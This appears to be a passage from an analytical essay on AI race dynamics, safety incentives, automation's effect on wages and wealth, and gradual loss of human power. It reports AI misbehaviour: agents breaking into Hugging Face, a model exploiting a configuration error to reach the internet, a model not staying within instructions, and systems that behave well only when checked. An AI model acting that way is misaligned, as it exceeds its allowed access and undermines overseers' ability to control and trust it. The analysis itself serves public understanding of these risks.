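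O'Neill and colleagues want developers to prefer tools to agents, and to replace maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one to an extreme. They suggest giving AI the goal of meeting everyone's basic needs within the planet's ecological limits. This is a better goal than maximising output, but it doesn't remove the alignment problem. Someone would still have to turn needs and limits into a score, and a system could meet a limit on resource use by reducing the number of people. It could also keep gathering power to make sure it never missed the target.

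An earlier paper describes a danger that remains even if engineers solve the alignment problem. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, imagines superintelligent systems that faithfully run companies in an almost unregulated market. Companies grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep:

retained earnings = output − wages − payments to owners − depreciation − taxes

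Companies that keep more of their earnings grow faster and displace the others. Suppose two automated firms both earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays 4% to its shareholders and reinvests 6%, while the other reinvests everything. After fifty years, the second is more than six times as large as the first. Salvador Pueyo argues that this kind of selection would push wages down to the minimum people need to survive, or to nothing if machines did all the work, and would eventually end payments to owners. Governments would still collect some taxes, at a level negotiated with the companies, but mainly to serve the market. In the end, "humans are either absent or exploited for no purpose". He finds some hope in this, because the rich would lose too and so have a reason to support change.

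Pueyo's conclusion depends heavily on politics not intervening. Shareholders can now sue a company or replace its directors, and few people would invest in a firm that promised never to pay anyone. These protections rely on courts and governments that people still control, and the argument is best read as a reason to keep that control. Similar selection could also occur between states if the ones that spent least on their citizens could afford the strongest armies.

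### Will the market pay for safety?

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, made a related argument in a May 2026 lecture published by the Australian Treasury. He treats the risk of extinction as depending on two quantities that build up over time. One is dangerous capability, such as more powerful models and greater autonomy. The other is defensive capacity, such as alignment research, testing and institutions willing to delay a release. The risk rises if dangerous capability grows much faster than defensive capacity. Leigh expects this to happen because capability brings private profit, while much of the benefit of safety goes to rivals, other countries and people not yet born.

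Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $100 million on a safeguard that would reduce the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The safeguard is worth $2 billion to the world. But the company can lose only its own $500 billion, so the safeguard is worth at most $50 million to the company, which won't buy it. This would be true even if the company had no competitors.

Leigh thinks the problem extends beyond markets. Every country benefits when one of them makes AI safer, so each government is tempted to let others pay for it. Voters rarely notice a disaster that didn't happen, so preventing one does little to help a politician win elections. His argument therefore also applies to a state-owned AI industry, though a government has to care about more of the damage than a company does.

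The opposing view is that competition encourages safety because customers want AI they can rely on. A bank, for example, won't pay for an agent that sometimes takes money from the wrong account. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers began largely as safety research. It made models easier to control and later helped make ChatGPT useful enough to sell, but ChatGPT's success then intensified the race between AI companies.

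Insurance can strengthen the pressure for reliability. In the 19th century, steam boilers exploded often and killed many people. From the 1860s, American insurers employed engineers to inspect the boilers they covered, because each explosion cost them money. This worked because explosions were frequent enough to learn from and small enough to insure.

An AI system that behaves well only when somebody is checking will look reliable to customers, so the market could reward concealment as readily as real safety. Courts can make a company worth $500 billion pay for other people's losses, but only up to $500 billion, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a case. Liability and demand for reliability should work well against common failures, and fixing those gives developers useful practice. Both incentives are much weaker against the rare failures that matter most for survival.

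### What the companies did in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't make its next models safe enough. It then replaced this promise with a policy that it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. The change is also some of the clearest evidence of competitive pressure, because a company known for its concern about safety weakened a promise and tied the new one to its rivals' progress.

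OpenAI's decisions in the summer and autumn were more encouraging. It paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In September it again paused training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

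More than 1,100 employees of AI companies (over 1,300 according to Fudenberg and Koh) signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI (the most advanced systems). On 29 September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

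OpenAI's second pause lasted about four weeks. The company resumed training on 23 October after tightening security and barring internet access during the training of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The pause led to these safeguards but not to a lasting slowdown.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the move. He called the six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay would use up about half of it.

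The company also now waits 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into more capable AI. Amodei asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following them, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

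Neither company would have done any of this if slowing down alone meant certain defeat. But Tech Trenches' sceptical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when training begins. The company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. It had already disclosed the delay to investors in October as a business risk, and it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The newsletter still accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

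WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. The shares were joining a major index, and funds that track it had to buy them, so we can't tell how much the delay contributed. But the rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that markets punish every company that slows down.

Meanwhile, AI models kept getting more capable. METR, a non-profit that tests them, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

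Both of Leigh's stocks grew at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the weeks of work its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the Hugging Face break-in. Between March and October, OpenAI's agents went from succeeding at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours to succeeding at 46%. The two figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether safety is catching up.

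Little seems to have come of the White House accord so far. In November OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text they haven't seen, and proposed that companies use this measure to agree on limits. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the proposal to the accord's promise of shared standards. OpenAI admitted that publishing the measurements would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Such openness would usually be dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it helps rivals slow down together.

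Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says the companies then become much more interested in them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this tactic but objects to the strategy behind it, because Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to set an example, and this encourages everyone else to go faster. He also thinks the best current practice is far from good enough, so a race to match it wouldn't make superintelligence safe.

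### Profit, national rivalry or ambition?

Profit can't explain how the race began. In 2015 Altman suggested to Elon Musk that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be better if Google didn't do it first. They founded OpenAI as a non-profit with no product to sell. Six years later, a group of OpenAI's employees left to found Anthropic, largely because of disagreements about safety. Both groups of founders feared what someone else would do with the technology and trusted themselves to do better, and both added a competitor. This belief can drive a race without greed, although it is also convenient for people who want power.

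Profit explains the scale much better. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November, and people seldom invest that much without expecting a return. Profit can also soften personal rivalries. Musk sued OpenAI for $150 billion and lost because he had waited too long. In August OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to a coding tool owned by Musk's company SpaceX, saying it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. On 2 December the two companies agreed to continue the arrangement with stronger protections, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

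National rivalry is the usual reason for not stopping AI development altogether. Amodei wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. It also notes that the Trump administration already cites the fear of losing ground to argue against regulation.

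This fear need not lead to a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race or observe a moratorium. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a state, losing safely is worth 0.6, and a disaster is worth 0. If neither state races, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.8. Racing alone might guarantee victory, but with a 50% chance of disaster it is worth only 0.5, so a selfish state should hold back if its rival does. If its rival is racing, holding back is worth 0.3 and joining in is worth 0.4. With these invented numbers, the two states would both hold back if they trusted each other and would both race if they didn't. If the chance of disaster were only 10%, a selfish state would race whatever the other did.

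Amodei estimates that American AI companies are at most a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If he is right, the American companies could all spend three months on safety together and probably still be ahead of China. A short delay is therefore prevented mainly by competition between American companies, and an American law could remove that obstacle. A delay of a year or more would also require an agreement with China. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the competing companies, so he has an interest in how these estimates are used. A pause would also help China more if its spies could steal the American models in the meantime.

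### The owners' money

Concentrated wealth may also affect the AI race independently of competition. Rich individuals funded much of its early stage, when the technology was too speculative for most investors. OpenAI had billionaire backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about extinction from AI, led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried led the next. In a more equal world, these companies might have started later or not at all.

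Large fortunes are less necessary now, because pension funds and other institutions that invest the savings of millions of people could finance AI even if nobody was very rich. Inequality still affects who makes decisions about AI. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can keep spending on AI even if most of the other shareholders want him to stop. He could also decide to slow down without their permission.

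AI companies and their owners also spend money on politics. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and made it easier to sue them if they didn't. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. But Musk supported it, Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and some opponents were academics with no obvious financial interest. A year later, the governor signed a milder law that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

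In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The group says it wants a single national framework instead of many state laws, and it campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

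By the end of November, the positions were harder to classify. UA.News reports that Brockman and Altman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, a few hours after Amodei had asked for legislation. Some critics also distrust these requests. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, as saying that regulation aimed at companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut out newcomers. A rule can protect the largest companies and still make AI safer, so the motive behind it doesn't determine whether it is a good rule.

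More equal wealth would reduce only some of this spending. Without a large fortune, Brockman couldn't have been a major donor to Leading the Future. But Google and Meta could still pay lobbyists from their revenue, no matter how many people owned their shares.

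## How far could AI concentrate income and wealth?

If AI does much of the work that people now do for pay, the shareholders who own it could become far richer than any of today's political donors. How much income moves from workers to owners depends mainly on whether AI replaces workers or makes them more productive.

### Replacing workers or helping them

Economists often describe what an economy produces with this formula:

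Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. The number a sets capital's weight in production, and r sets how easily capital can take the place of labour. Economists express that ease as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is 2 and wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 2% more machines per worker. In a competitive market,

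labour share = (1 − a)L^r ÷ [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

Suppose that a is 0.4 and capital per worker grows from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the labour share falls from 60% to 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 10 + 0.6), or about 13%. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the labour share rises from 60% to 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 0.01 + 0.6), or about 99%.

| Per worker | At the start | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 0.5 |
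|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 21.2 | 1.66 |
| Wages | 0.60 | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| Income from capital | 0.40 | 18.4 | 0.01 |
| Labour share | 60% | 13% | 99% |

A haulage firm with ten drivers gains nothing from its thousandth lorry, but it would pay a lot for an eleventh driver. The economy with an elasticity of 0.5 is a less extreme case, where capital is so plentiful that it earns almost nothing. If the lorries could partly drive themselves, the thousandth would still make money, and most of the income would go to their owners.

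Wages rise in both economies, and rise more in the one where the labour share collapses. A falling labour share usually means more inequality, but not necessarily poverty.

In the past, capital and labour have mostly needed each other. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence of this for the United States. They argue that AI and robots able to do all work would push the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, above 1. Most of today's AI is still a tool that somebody has to direct and check, so it may be closer to a lorry, which needs a driver.

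The tasks that AI can't yet do are bottlenecks, and they can matter more than the tasks it can do. Suppose that designing a bridge takes 90 hours of calculation and 10 hours of an engineer's judgement, and that AI can do the calculation for free. Each engineer can then design ten times as many bridges, but extra computing can't raise that number further. If people want many more bridges, engineers' pay will rise. Once an AI system can exercise the judgement too, no engineer can charge more than the system costs to run. The labour share could therefore hold steady or rise for years while AI improves, then fall quickly when the last bottlenecks go. This makes a stable labour share today weak evidence about what full automation would do.

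### When machines join the workforce

The formula treats AI as more capital, but *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) treats it as more workers. In its model, output depends on ordinary capital and total labour, which is the sum of human and machine labour. Adding machine labour lowers human wages and raises the return on everything labour needs, such as buildings and tools. The owners of these assets gain exactly what workers lose, not counting what the new machines earn.

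In a simple version with invented numbers, a hundred robots join a hundred people whose wages make up 60% of output. Wages fall by 24%, and the return on the existing buildings and tools rises by 52%. If investors then double the buildings and tools, wages recover to their old level. But output has doubled and robots do half the work, so people's wages make up only 30% of it.

That recovery depends on being able to produce more of everything. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz found that if production needs something in fixed supply, such as land, wages fall and landowners get the gains. Workers can lose even if factories need little land, because they compete for housing with people whose incomes are soaring. However, a government could in principle tax land to compensate workers without discouraging production, because the tax wouldn't reduce the amount of land.

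Innovators can also get rich by charging more for an invention than it cost to develop. In response, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest stronger competition policy, changes to patents and giving workers shares in companies. They are more worried that superhuman AI could take a growing share of the world's scarce resources and push ordinary people below the income they need to survive. This is the clearest route in their paper from inequality to mass death. It requires that people's work is worth less than food and shelter, that they have no property, and that they get no help from a government in an enormously rich economy.

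### From income to fortunes

The effect of a low labour share depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel report that the poorest half of American households own 1% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the richest 1% own 54%. If the poorer half of a country received 1% of capital income and 20% of wages (the 20% is invented), it would receive 12.4% of national income at a labour share of 60%, and 3.5% at a labour share of 13%. In the example with an elasticity of 2, its income would still be about six times higher than before, because output would be 21 times higher.

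Fortunes also compound. If the richest group starts with 10% of all wealth and its wealth grows by 6% a year while everyone else's grows by 4%, it will own 43% after a century and 83% after two. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow this way because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when owners accumulated more machines, the return on each machine fell and workers became more valuable, so the process corrected itself. They think full automation would remove this correction, because machines would be useful without workers.

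Under full automation, nobody could catch up by working, and a family that spent its fortune could not earn it back. Trammell and Patel conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when it began and who saved and invested most patiently, or to their heirs. They expect small investors to do worse partly because many young companies are open only to large private investors. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

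The conclusion holds only if property rights, differences in how much people save, and a political system that lets inequality grow all last for generations. The argument is a much better guide to what full automation would do to an economy with today's rules than to who will own the world's wealth in 2150.

### Does the labour share have to reach zero?

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could greatly reduce the labour share, but doubts that the share would fall to zero. In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that people stop adding capital when the return on it no longer covers depreciation (the value that machines lose each year) plus what savers require to delay spending. The labour share could approach zero while people's work keeps some value only if the return stayed above that threshold however much capital there was.

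The earlier example shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose the economy starts with capital worth one year's output and an elasticity of 2. The return on an extra unit of capital starts at 40% a year and falls towards 16% as capital accumulates, but never goes below that.

| Return that investors need, before depreciation | Capital per worker stops growing at | Final labour share |
|---|---|---|
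| 10% | Never stops | Approaches 0% |
| 20% | 36 times its starting level | 20% |
| 33% | 2 times its starting level | 52% |

Albrecht thinks 33% is plausible for advanced AI, with 3% for patience and 30% for depreciation, because each year's chips and models make the last year's obsolete. But obsolescence is a weaker reason to expect a limit than it seems. Old machines lose value because new ones do more for the same money, so the economy's effective capital can keep growing even if investors only replace what they have. Land, energy and services that people want from other people are better reasons to expect a limit. A labour share of 20% would still be an enormous change, so Albrecht's reply matters more for theories about the very distant future than for concerns about the next fifty years.

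### What taxes can do

Trammell and Patel think a global tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes, is essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality under full automation. A country would struggle to impose such a tax on its own. Suppose investors have equal amounts of capital in two countries and put all their new investment in the one with lower taxes. If they earn 5% a year, it takes around a decade for that country to have twice as much capital as the other. If they earn 100% a year, it takes a year at most. Robot factories would also be easier to move than today's, since they wouldn't need skilled workers nearby.

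Albrecht argues in Economic Forces that even with international agreement, people could avoid a tax on capital by saving less. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on returns means that investments have to earn 5% before tax. Fewer investments earn that much, so workers have less equipment and wages fall. Albrecht argues that the easy substitution between capital and labor in Trammell and Patel's theory makes this worse, because firms cut back on capital more sharply when it becomes expensive.

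This is a serious objection while most people live on wages, if savers really are that unwilling to accept a lower return. It is much weaker in a fully automated economy, where people would have no wages to lose. A tax would still slow growth there, as Trammell and Patel admit, but people who would otherwise get nothing are better off with a small share of the slower-growing economy.

Governments could also tax spending at a flat rate and pay the revenue back equally to everyone. Trammell and Patel note that this wouldn't discourage saving, though it would still let ownership become concentrated. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income if all national income ends up going to owners. Taxing land and other natural resources avoids the problem of capital moving away, but Trammell and Patel put natural resources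 at only about 5% of world income, so for a long time such taxes wouldn't be enough on their own.

### Inequality between countries

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They have had little equipment per worker, so importing existing machines and methods can raise output quickly. Low wages also attract foreign companies to build factories there. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop under full automation, because a robot costs about the same to run in Bangladesh as in Germany. A country with twenty times as much capital per person as another would then stay about twenty times as rich.

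Natural resources might help some countries, such as the Gulf states whose oil has attracted data centres. But they provide only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

Redistribution is also harder across borders. The American government could tax the owners of AI companies and send the money to Americans who lost their jobs, but Bangladesh cannot tax shareholders in California. Rich countries currently give about a third of 1% of their national income in official aid. But if AI is cheap to use, it could be especially valuable in places with few doctors, teachers or engineers. Poor countries could then become much better off even while the income gap between them and rich countries grew.

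### The worst case

In January 2025, Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at the University of Oxford, described a far more extreme outcome in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, in which most of humanity could end up destitute or dead even if AI stays under human control. Carvalho (2025) calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but disastrous possibility, and doesn't estimate its probability.

His scenario begins with governments that want economic growth and fear falling behind China. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and limit competition between them. The companies buy power suppliers, chip makers and other firms. Their customers also become dependent on them. A company that has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its business around AI can't easily go back, so its AI supplier can take most of the savings by raising the price.

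The owners then stop needing workers and, eventually, customers. Carvalho imagines a wealthy family that converts its car factory to make robots, which grow the family's food and run its household. The family sells nothing, so the state has no transactions to tax, and measured national income shrinks. Meanwhile, other people see little point in competing with AI, so they learn fewer skills and become easier to replace. Welfare states and public education no longer serve the elite's economic interests, and the political effects of this could be worse than the poverty itself.

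Some of these steps are much more plausible than others. Companies already exploit customers who can't switch suppliers. The collapse of human skill is more doubtful, since millions of people still learn chess decades after computers surpassed humans at it. Carvalho notes that Go players improved by studying AI's moves. He concedes that the first part of the scenario weakens if advanced AI is cheap to build, which he thought more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model that month.

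If the rich withdrew into a self-sufficient robot economy, everyone else could still farm, build and trade with each other, much as people do now. They would be excluded from the new wealth but would not starve, unless the rich also took the land, energy and minerals everyone else needed. The closest historical precedent Carvalho gives is colonialism, in which settlers took indigenous peoples' land. Both his scenario and Korinek and Stiglitz's therefore depend on whether ordinary people keep enough resources to live on when nobody needs their work.

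### What has happened by 2026

Very little of this has appeared in the data on jobs and wages. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed records from the American payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment at the firms in these records grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. They found no evidence of economy-wide job losses.

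Young workers are the exception. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% in July 2025. The gap comes mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra dismissals, and base pay hasn't adjusted in the same way. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

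The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly for assistance, which suggests that AI is a cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge from experience, which would explain why beginners are affected first. If they are right, companies may also be reducing their own future supply of experienced workers.

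Other explanations remain possible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which may have hurt hiring in the occupations that AI also affects, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or account for remote work. Education is harder to rule out, because the gap shrinks when they account for it. So are causes that predate ChatGPT, because some differences between occupations began before its release. SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford University, reports that other researchers have found similar effects in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in the last weeks of that year, so a decline that began much earlier would need another cause.

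The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and the sample contains too many large firms to represent the whole economy. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably explains some of it, but nobody knows how much.

Even if AI caused the entire 19% shortfall, the effect on the labour share would be small. Suppose young workers in exposed jobs earned 3% of all wages, a deliberately high figure chosen for illustration. The shortfall would then cut total wages by about 0.6%. If owners kept all of that money and none of the young people found other work, a labour share of 60% would fall by about a third of a percentage point.

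AI's effect on wealth is easier to see. Carvalho notes that the chip designer Nvidia was worth $338 billion before ChatGPT's release and over $3.3 trillion at the end of 2024. If its shares were distributed the way American households' stocks are overall, the richest 1% gained about $1.6 trillion from the rise and the poorest half about $30 billion. These gains depend on how much investors expect companies to earn, so they could disappear. AI companies' revenue can also grow rapidly without producing much profit, because they spend so heavily on computers.

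Most of the decline in American workers' share of income came before companies could have replaced many people with chatbots. Trammell and Patel report that owners' share of income in American business outside farming has recently been as high as 44%, compared with a historical range of 20% to 40% in rich countries, although the figure for the whole economy is lower and has changed less. Carvalho cites a study from 2022 that already put American workers' share at its lowest since the Great Depression.

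## Could concentrated wealth and AI together take power away from most people?

If workers' political power depends on their work, a falling labour share would mean they lose power as well as money. Rulers and firms have always needed other people to grow food, fight wars, pay taxes and buy goods, and this need gives people leverage. Under apartheid, Black South Africans had no vote in national elections and their unions had no legal standing, but the country's mines and factories depended on their labour. A wave of strikes began in Durban in 1973. In 1979 the government legally recognised Black unions, which later became one of the main forces against apartheid.

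A rough calculation shows how AI could weaken this leverage. Suppose that a government has a revenue of 100, of which 90 depends on people's work. If half the workers go on strike, it loses 45, so it does better to accept any demand that costs less than that. If AI later does most of the work and only 10 still depends on people, the same strike costs the government 5. It can now refuse a demand costing 20 that it would once have accepted. (The numbers are invented.)

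People who do useful work don't always have power, and some people have power without doing it. Slave owners in the American South depended on the labor of the people they enslaved, but used force to stop them from withholding it. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they receive a large share of public spending because they vote and because younger voters expect to grow old too.

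### How people could lose influence without an AI revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also need people to function, so there is a limit to how badly they can treat them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the steering, and that we overlook it because no society has ever been without it. AI that does most jobs better or more cheaply than people would weaken both the steering and the dependence.

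In the economy, people would start to lose power through ordinary business decisions. Companies have reason to replace workers with AI systems, which can work all night, can be copied in minutes and have no minimum wage. Young people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which makes them easier to replace. Wages might rise for years while some essential tasks still need people, and then collapse. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most consumers get their money from work. Without wages or some substitute, they would have less influence over what businesses produce. Firms would also let AI systems choose more of their investments and suppliers, since waiting for a person to approve each choice would put them behind their rivals.

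The state needs people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. A government that treats the public too harshly risks losing the loyalty of its forces, because they come from that public. Automated weapons and surveillance would remove much of this risk. If AI also drafts and interprets laws, the laws could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

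Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as ideas and customs that spread from person to person and compete, a little like organisms. A very harmful belief tends to die out because it destroys the community that holds it, but it might survive if AI systems could spread it without a healthy human community. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is weak evidence that harmful beliefs could spread without people, because Sydney spread largely through people who found it entertaining, and Kulveit and colleagues say it did little harm.

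When people lose influence over the economy, government or culture, it becomes harder for them to keep influence over the others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on lobbying and advertising. A government that gets most of its tax from these companies has less reason to regulate them, and citizens who rely on AI for their news may find it harder to organise against the companies or the government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between governments, markets and public opinion can do damage as well as provide the checks people usually expect. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking.

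People could lose power without any AI system rebelling, and with every system doing what its user asked. A manager might use AI to cut costs, a minister might adopt it out of worry about a rival country, and a lonely person might turn to a chatbot because she finds it more patient than her friends. This is why Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning individual AI systems wouldn't be enough to prevent this loss of power.

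### Who would be giving the orders?

If AI systems follow instructions, though, somebody must give them. A shareholder who hires a fund manager still owns the money and can dismiss the manager. By the same reasoning, owners and voters could let AI do nearly all the work of running firms and governments and still decide its goals.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could oversee AI closely enough, because its work would be too fast, too extensive and too complex. If an AI system made 1,000 business decisions a day and each took ten minutes to review, one person could check only 48 in an eight-hour day, so checking them all would take 21 people. But control doesn't always require checking everything. Tax authorities examine only a small fraction of returns, and the possibility of an audit deters many people from cheating.

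Spot checks work only if the reviewer can recognise a bad decision and the system behaves the same way when it isn't being checked. Neither is certain unless the alignment problem is solved. If it is, an owner could ask her AI whether she is losing control and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with other AI systems. They don't fully explain why systems obedient enough not to rebel would be unable to help their owners stay in charge. Their best answer is that an owner who keeps overruling a faster system may lose her business to a competitor who doesn't.

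Owning the old economy's assets doesn't guarantee power in a new one. The AI researcher Beren Millidge points out that England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, not to AI, and many aristocrats stayed rich for generations.

Voters could tax the owners and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. People would depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, and a future government could use the payments to control them. Pensioners' experience suggests that voters can protect people who don't work, but pensioners have always lived among workers who share their interests. No country has yet held elections when hardly anyone's work was needed.

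The objection about orders is therefore stronger for owners than for everyone else. Reliable, obedient AI would reduce the risk that nobody is in charge, but it could also make it easier for a few people to control everyone else.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments live on money that doesn't come from their citizens' work, usually from selling oil or gas. Political scientists call them rentier states. *The Intelligence Curse*, a series by Drago and Laine (2025), argues that with AI, powerful people and institutions would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as resource-rich states neglect their citizens today. The series predicts that companies will first stop hiring beginners and then lay off people higher up. The recent fall in hiring of young workers is consistent with the first step but is little evidence for the rest.

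In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the American programmer and lawyer Matthew Butterick argues that the most neglected danger is AI that works as intended. He represents people who are suing AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He notes that income and payroll taxes provided 84% of American federal revenue in 2023, which means mass unemployment would cut that revenue just as more people needed help.

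He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI will make people materially better off. He expects AI companies to hand out the benefits themselves, as in the company towns of the 19th century, because this would keep taxes low and leave them in control. A company could cut off a customer who insulted it, whereas an American who insults the government keeps her unemployment benefit because the constitution protects her speech. People who relied on the company for food and health care might also take its side against an elected government.

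Part of this argument weakens his case. If companies would pay for the public's political support, that support is valuable to them, so people still have some leverage. People would lose that leverage only if the companies or their allies could hold power without popular support.

Butterick points to the Gulf monarchies as examples of comfort without democracy. Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Oman give their citizens generous housing, education and health care, and charge them little tax. But none of them was a democracy before it had oil, so they aren't evidence that oil destroys democracy.

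Butterick treats Venezuela, once a democracy, as the clearest warning. After his election in 1998, Hugo Chávez used oil money to pay for popular social programmes, put loyalists in charge of the national oil company and took control of the courts. But Venezuela had already been a democracy for four decades while depending largely on oil. Chávez won after a long period of low oil prices and falling living standards, which suggests that unreliable income helped weaken its democracy.

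Norway kept its democracy after companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. It already had strong institutions, and it now saves its surplus in a public fund worth more than $2 trillion. Butterick thinks even Norway has suffered, citing careless public spending, unemployment and student dropouts. But its unemployment rate is usually below the European Union's average, and none of these problems means a loss of democracy. Timor-Leste is a harder test because it is poor and became independent only in 2002. Petroleum has paid for most of its public spending, yet its voters have repeatedly changed their government.

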